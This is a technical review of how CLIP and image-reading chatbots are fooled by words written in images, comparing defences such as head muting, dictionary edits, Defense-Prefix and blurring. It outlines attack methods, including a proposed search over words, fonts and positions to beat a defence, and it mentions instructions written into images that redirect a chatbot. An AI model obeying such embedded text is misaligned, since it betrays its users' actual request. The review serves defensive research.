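In their abstract, Joseph and colleagues claim state-of-the-art performance against typographic attacks. The dictionary alone beats Defense-Prefix only on PAINT, by one percentage point, or about one of the dataset's 110 photographs. It trails Defense-Prefix by one point on RTA-100 and by four on Disentangling.

Using both defences together scores five points higher than the better single defence on Disentangling, and the same as the better one on the other two sets. The prefix changes only the text vectors and the dictionary edit changes only the image vector, so it's plausible that each fixes some errors that the other leaves.

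The abstract also reports that disentanglement worked best in the middle layers, but that finding comes from two other tasks. The team classified celebrity portraits by gender after removing features for blond hair, and classified birds as waterbirds or landbirds after removing features for the background. With their stricter selection rule, the best layers were 7 and 8 for the portraits and layer 2 for the birds, counting from 0 to 11. They removed text features only in the last layer, so there is no evidence about which layer works best for that. Earlier layers might well be worse, because probes can't detect the written word in the class token until the second half of the network.

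A more serious gap is that the appendix has no neuron or random-feature ablations for typographic attacks. The portrait and bird experiments included both, with neurons chosen by the same rule as the dictionary features. On the portrait group that CLIP classified worst, ablating dictionary features raised accuracy from 77.8% to 81.1%, while ablating neurons raised it to 78.9% at best and ablating random features didn't raise it. With a looser selection rule, the figures were 86.7% for features and 80.6% for neurons. The dictionary did help on these tasks, but written words may be easier to remove than hair colour, since a plain linear projection removes them well. In that case, neurons might have worked as well as features.

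### Muting heads

Hufe and colleagues report that switching off the heads they selected raised accuracy by 12 to 17 points on RTA-100, 15 to 22 on PAINT and 9 to 31 on Disentangling, depending on the model. On ordinary photographs, accuracy changed by no more than one point, except that ViT-L lost 1.7 points on types of aircraft and 1.2 on dishes of food.

They also trained Defense-Prefix for the same ViT-L. Muting did better than Defense-Prefix on RTA-100 (71.0% against 62.2%) and PAINT (76.4% against 71.8%), but far worse on Disentangling (60.6% against 82.8%).

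Liu and colleagues left the dictionary edit of Joseph and colleagues out of their comparison because they lacked its code, but they suggest that steering dictionary features works at best about as well as Defense-Prefix, and that muting heads works better. The evidence for this is weak because the dictionary edit has been tried only on one small model. Defense-Prefix is in all three tests, so it can serve as a rough common reference. In the 2026 test, muting heads by clarity in the smallest model, ViT-B/16, changed the score relative to Defense-Prefix by +0.5 points on RTA-100, −0.7 on PAINT and +1.8 on Disentangling. On ViT-B/32, the dictionary edit differed from the prefix by −1, +1 and −4 points on the same datasets. At this size both methods are about as good as the prefix. Muting has a large advantage only in larger models, where Defense-Prefix does much worse. On Disentangling, the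 prefix reaches 84.4% with ViT-B/16 but only 50.0% with ViT-bigG/14. Nobody has tested the dictionary edit on these larger models.

The 2026 comparison is also uneven, because its scores on two of the test sets fit different numbers of photographs for different methods. On Disentangling, the undefended ViT-bigG/14 scores 42.5%, which is 68 of 160 photographs and can't be a whole number out of 180. Defense-Prefix scores 67.2% with ViT-H/14, which is 121 of 180 and can't be a whole number out of 160. The extra 20 photographs are probably the set's clean ones. If so, the scores of Defense-Prefix and Dyslexify are a few points too high, and the lead of Liu and colleagues on this set is larger than it looks. On PAINT, the scores of the two rival defences fit 103 photographs instead of 110, which makes the small differences there hard to interpret. Hufe and colleagues had reported higher scores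 for Dyslexify than the 2026 comparison does, averaging 68.5% on RTA-100, 72.2% on PAINT and 70.7% on Disentangling. Compared with those averages, muting by nTAS is about two points better on RTA-100, slightly worse on PAINT and five points better on Disentangling.

### Does the choice of heads matter?

To test whether muting any large group of late heads would weaken the written word's influence, Liu and colleagues also muted 20 random sets of late heads in each model, each as large as the set they had selected by clarity. On photographs with added text, the average effect of the random sets ranged from a loss of 5.1 points to a gain of 7.9, and it was negative in three of the five models. Muting the selected heads gained 12.8 to 23.3 points, more than the best random set in every model, though the margin in ViT-bigG/14 was only 0.2 points.

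Random muting also lowered accuracy on clean photographs by 3.9 to 11.6 points on average, and by 62 points in one draw. Muting the selected heads, by contrast, helps against attacks and does little harm otherwise. In ViT-H/14, muting random sets of heads still recovered about a third as much accuracy as muting the selected heads, so part of the gain in that model comes from muting late heads of any kind.

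The dictionary's role in choosing heads is less clear. On held-out images, muting the whole group of heads that nTAS chose from dictionaries with one encoder per head recovered 12.5 points in ViT-B/16 and 15.3 in ViT-H/14. Muting the group that nTAS chose from an ordinary dictionary recovered 14.4 and 17.6. Muting the group chosen by Clarity, which does need the separate encoders, recovered 19.1 and 14.9. So in both models, the dictionary with separate encoders has a real advantage only for choosing heads without added text.

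### Muting only when a head is active

Muting a head on every image is wasteful if most images contain no text. Liu and colleagues therefore also tried adaptive muting. For each selected head $i$, they measure the length of the vector that it adds to the class token:

$$\varphi_i(x) = \Big\|\,W^{O}_{(i)} \sum_t a_t\, \mathbf{v}_t(x)\Big\|$$

Here $a_t$ is the class token's attention weight on token $t$, $\mathbf{v}_t$ is that token's value vector, and $W^{O}_{(i)}$ is the part of the output matrix that belongs to the head. On a set of clean images, they calculate the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of this length. When a new image arrives, they mute the head only if

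$$\frac{\varphi_i(x) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i} > \theta$$

They chose $\theta$ for each model based on the model's accuracy on attacked images from half of ImageNet-100-Text-D, then tested on the other half and the other datasets.

Adaptive muting mainly helps one model, ViT-bigG/14. Static muting by clarity lowered that model's accuracy on clean photographs by 3.3 points, although the abstract gives the loss as at most 1%. Adaptive muting reduced the loss to 0.4 points. The other four models had each lost less than a point, so there was little to recover. With nTAS, the average loss on clean photographs went from 0.4 points to 0.3, but accuracy under attack fell by 0.5 to 2.8 points.

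Liu and colleagues argue that clean images rarely trigger the muting. But for several models the best threshold was only 0.25 standard deviations, which about 40% of clean images would exceed if $\varphi_i$ followed a bell curve on them. The loss of accuracy on clean images is probably small mainly because muting these heads does little harm to object recognition.

### Blurring the text

A much simpler defence works better than Dyslexify on one benchmark. At a reviewer's suggestion, Hufe and colleagues ran a text detector on each image and blurred every box it found before giving the image to CLIP. On their ImageNet-100 photographs with added words, blurring beat muting for all five models:

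- 52.3% average accuracy with no defence
- 72.4% with Dyslexify
- 76.8% with blurring
- 76.2% with both

Blurring changed the accuracy on clean photographs by no more than 0.3 points. Unlike Dyslexify, it requires running a text detector on every image, and it doesn't show how CLIP processes words in images. But on this evidence, anyone who only wants a model that resists written words has little reason to prefer a dictionary to blurring.

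Blurring also provides a useful comparison for muting the heads. The same models scored 81.2% on the clean photographs, so the added words had lowered their score by 28.9 points. Muting recovered 69% of that loss and blurring 85%. Some of the loss that remains with blurring must come from the words covering part of the object, which no edit inside the network could repair. The gap of about four points between the two defences is a rough estimate of how much the written word still influences the models when the selected heads are muted. It is probably a little low, because the detector will have missed some words and because the team chose the heads using training images with added words of the same type.

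### What a clean separation would predict

If CLIP used entirely separate features to read text and recognize objects, removing the text features would not change its accuracy on ordinary photographs. It would also raise accuracy on attacked photographs to the level CLIP reaches on the same photographs without the added word. Removing the object features would not change CLIP's ability to read.

The results on ordinary photographs are close to the prediction. The dictionary edit lowers accuracy by 0.7 points, and muting usually lowers it by less than one. This is a fairly easy test, because classifying ImageNet photographs seldom requires reading. A stricter test would measure accuracy on things that people recognise partly by their lettering, such as packaged goods.

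Muting heads recovers only about two thirds of the accuracy lost on attacked photographs. This may be because some heads carry both words and objects, so the researchers couldn't mute them without losing accuracy elsewhere, or because reading is spread over more heads than the methods found.

Neither the dictionary study nor the studies of heads tested the third prediction. Testing it would mean setting the object features to zero and checking whether CLIP can still match a picture of a word to the word as text. The nearest evidence is the spelling projection of Materzyńska and colleagues, which reads words better than the full vector does but hardly recognises objects. This suggests that the experiment might succeed with well-chosen features.

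### How much reading is lost

Losing the ability to read is the intended effect of removing reading, so it doesn't count against separation, but it is still a drawback for anyone who needs the text. Hufe and colleagues measured this loss on IIIT5K, a collection of cropped images of single words. For each image, CLIP had to choose the right word from a list, which came in a shorter and a longer version. The table below gives the accuracy with the shorter list.

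| Model | Before muting | After muting | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 55.5 | 25.0 | 30.5 |
| ViT-L | 65.8 | 35.5 | 30.3 |
| ViT-H | 63.5 | 51.3 | 12.2 |
| ViT-g | 65.1 | 51.4 | 13.7 |
| ViT-bigG | 74.8 | 54.5 | 20.4 |

With the longer list, the losses ranged from 9 to 20 points. Hufe and colleagues conclude that the muted models are unsuitable for tasks where reading text is useful.

All five models can still read to some extent, so the muted heads aren't the only route for words to reach the class token. ViT-H and ViT-g kept about four fifths of their reading accuracy and ViT-B kept less than half, yet muting helped ViT-H and ViT-g slightly more against added words. Resistance to attacks therefore doesn't seem to be simply proportional to lost reading. This pattern may be chance, since there are only five models, or a cropped word that fills the picture may go through different heads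 from a small word beside an object.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives up legitimate reading by design, and leave measuring the loss to future work. Joseph and colleagues don't report a reading test either. Their ImageNet figure can't replace one, because a model that could no longer read at all might still lose less than a point on ImageNet.

Adaptive muting wouldn't solve this. It leaves images without text unchanged, but a head becomes active in the same way for a misleading note and for a road sign that someone wants to read, so the method can't distinguish between them.

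Defense-Prefix leaves the image vector unchanged, so one can still read the written word by using captions without the prefix. Accuracy scores don't measure this advantage.

In some applications, losing the ability to read text hardly matters. Hufe and colleagues tested a CLIP model that diagnoses skin lesions, a task in which text in the image is irrelevant. On one set of melanoma images, written labels reduced the model's accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%. Switching off attention heads restored it to 81.4%, and accuracy on images without labels rose slightly, to 84.4%.

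### Attacks that the tests leave out

Scrambled lettering triggers the selected heads as well as real words do, so a change of wording or font should not get past the defence. Liu and colleagues say that extreme warping, very low contrast or handwriting might. Handwriting is less of a gap than they suggest, because the notes in Materzyńska and colleagues' photographs are handwritten. An attacker might also look for writing that works through the heads in the middle of Liu and colleagues' ranking, which the defence doesn't mute.

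One could test attacks designed against Hufe and colleagues' defence by searching over words, fonts, sizes and positions on a muted model, much as Goh and colleagues searched over class names. Hufe and colleagues consider such tests infeasible because one can't use gradients to optimise a written word, but this search doesn't need gradients. It would be a fairer test than photographs taken before the defence existed, and it would apply equally to the dictionary edit.

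### Chatbots that look at images

Most chatbots, like LLaVA, use the patch tokens instead of CLIP's image vector, so removing a word from the class token may have no effect on them. Hufe and colleagues mention this as a limitation of Dyslexify, which changes only the class token.

Liu and colleagues adapted their method to the image networks of Gemma 3, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. They trained new dictionaries on each network, chose heads by their attribution to text, and set those heads' whole output to zero for every token. Then they asked each chatbot 3,166 multiple-choice questions about the object in a picture, first without an attack and then with misleading words at three levels of difficulty.

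The gains in Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL were between 1 and 2.5 points. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 had an accuracy of 94.6% without an attack and 49.9% under the easiest attack, which muting raised to 52.3%. In a second run of this model, the gain was only one point. In InternVL3.5, no result changed by more than 0.4 points, although adaptive muting switched off an average of 1.8 of the 9 selected heads per image. Those heads evidently have little to do with how InternVL3.5 reads.

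A random control further undermines the result. In Gemma 3, muting a random set of heads gave nearly the same accuracy as muting the same number of selected heads on the easy attacks (51.8% against 51.7%) and the medium ones (49.6% for both). Muting the selected heads did better only on the hardest attack, by 28 questions out of 3,166. The control used a single random draw. Liu and colleagues therefore don't claim that their choice of heads is better than chance in these models. In their earlier paper with random directions, they had described chatbots' gains on the same benchmark as substantial.

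Muting a few heads can keep the word from reaching the class token in a classifier, but a chatbot's language model gets the patches themselves, which makes the results less surprising. A patch containing part of a letter holds information about that letter from the first layer on, and muting late heads doesn't erase it.

### Reading or ignoring, depending on the question

These tests use RIO-Bench, a benchmark that Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues introduced in *Read or Ignore?* (2025). They argue that testing only object recognition rewards defences that ignore text, while a real system often has to read text as well. A self-driving car, for example, has to recognise pedestrians and read road signs.

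They used photographs with two sets of labels, one for the objects and one for questions about the text, so they could ask both kinds of question about the same scene, with and without an attack. For object questions, the attack was a word for a similar object that wasn't in the picture. For text questions, it was a phrase that contradicted the right answer, such as "Go" where a sign read "Stop". They placed this phrase away from the text the model had to read.

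Waseda and colleagues then compared two ways of fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5. In one, they trained it only on object questions about attacked images, which teaches it to ignore text. In the other, they trained it on attacked images with both kinds of question. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter version, as percentage accuracy:

| Training | Object, clean | Object, attacked | Text, clean | Text, attacked |
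|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 93.5 | 73.7 | 49.5 | 45.1 |
| object questions only | 97.6 | 98.1 | 30.3 | 22.6 |
| both kinds of question | 97.4 | 97.9 | 53.3 | 53.3 |

Training on object questions alone nearly eliminated the errors from misleading words, but it cut the model's reading accuracy by more than a third. In the 13-billion-parameter version, reading accuracy fell from 54.5% to 15.3%. Training on both kinds of question kept the protection and slightly improved reading. A model can therefore resist these attacks without reading worse, and the loss comes from a fixed rule that ignores text in every case.

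A fixed edit to CLIP's image network happens before anyone asks a question, so it treats a price tag the same way whether the question is about the price or the object. A dictionary with separate features for words and objects could in principle avoid this problem, because one could leave the word features on for questions about the text and set them to zero for questions about the object. Joseph and colleagues have most of what such a switch would need, but they applied their edit to every image.

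Another approach is to tell the image network what to represent. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes a network that takes a written instruction along with the picture. When an ImageNet image has the name of another class written on it, the network can represent either the object or the word, depending on the instruction. Instructing it to ignore text makes it more resistant to typographic attacks, in a test that reduces the accuracy of ordinary models to 48.3%.

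Separate scores for reading are also becoming more common in tests of new defences. *QuISE* (2026) presents a defence for chatbots that edits the parts of an image irrelevant to the question. Its tests include 500 questions from each of two datasets in which the answer is written in the picture. It leaves CLIP-based defences such as Defense-Prefix and Dyslexify out of the reading test because they can't answer open-ended questions. Comparing them fairly would need a reading test that suits a classifier, such as the word lists that Hufe and colleagues used.

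Larger language models may reduce the conflict between reading well and resisting typographic attacks, without any special defence. The versions of LLaVA with larger language models were harder to fool, and Westerhoff and colleagues point to published benchmark scores on which those versions also read better. They also cite Kimura and colleagues (2024), who found that models that read better were easier to mislead. Kimura and colleagues studied written instructions meant to give the chatbot a different task, so the two findings may not conflict. A model can learn that a note on an apple doesn't change what the apple is and still follow a note that contains instructions.
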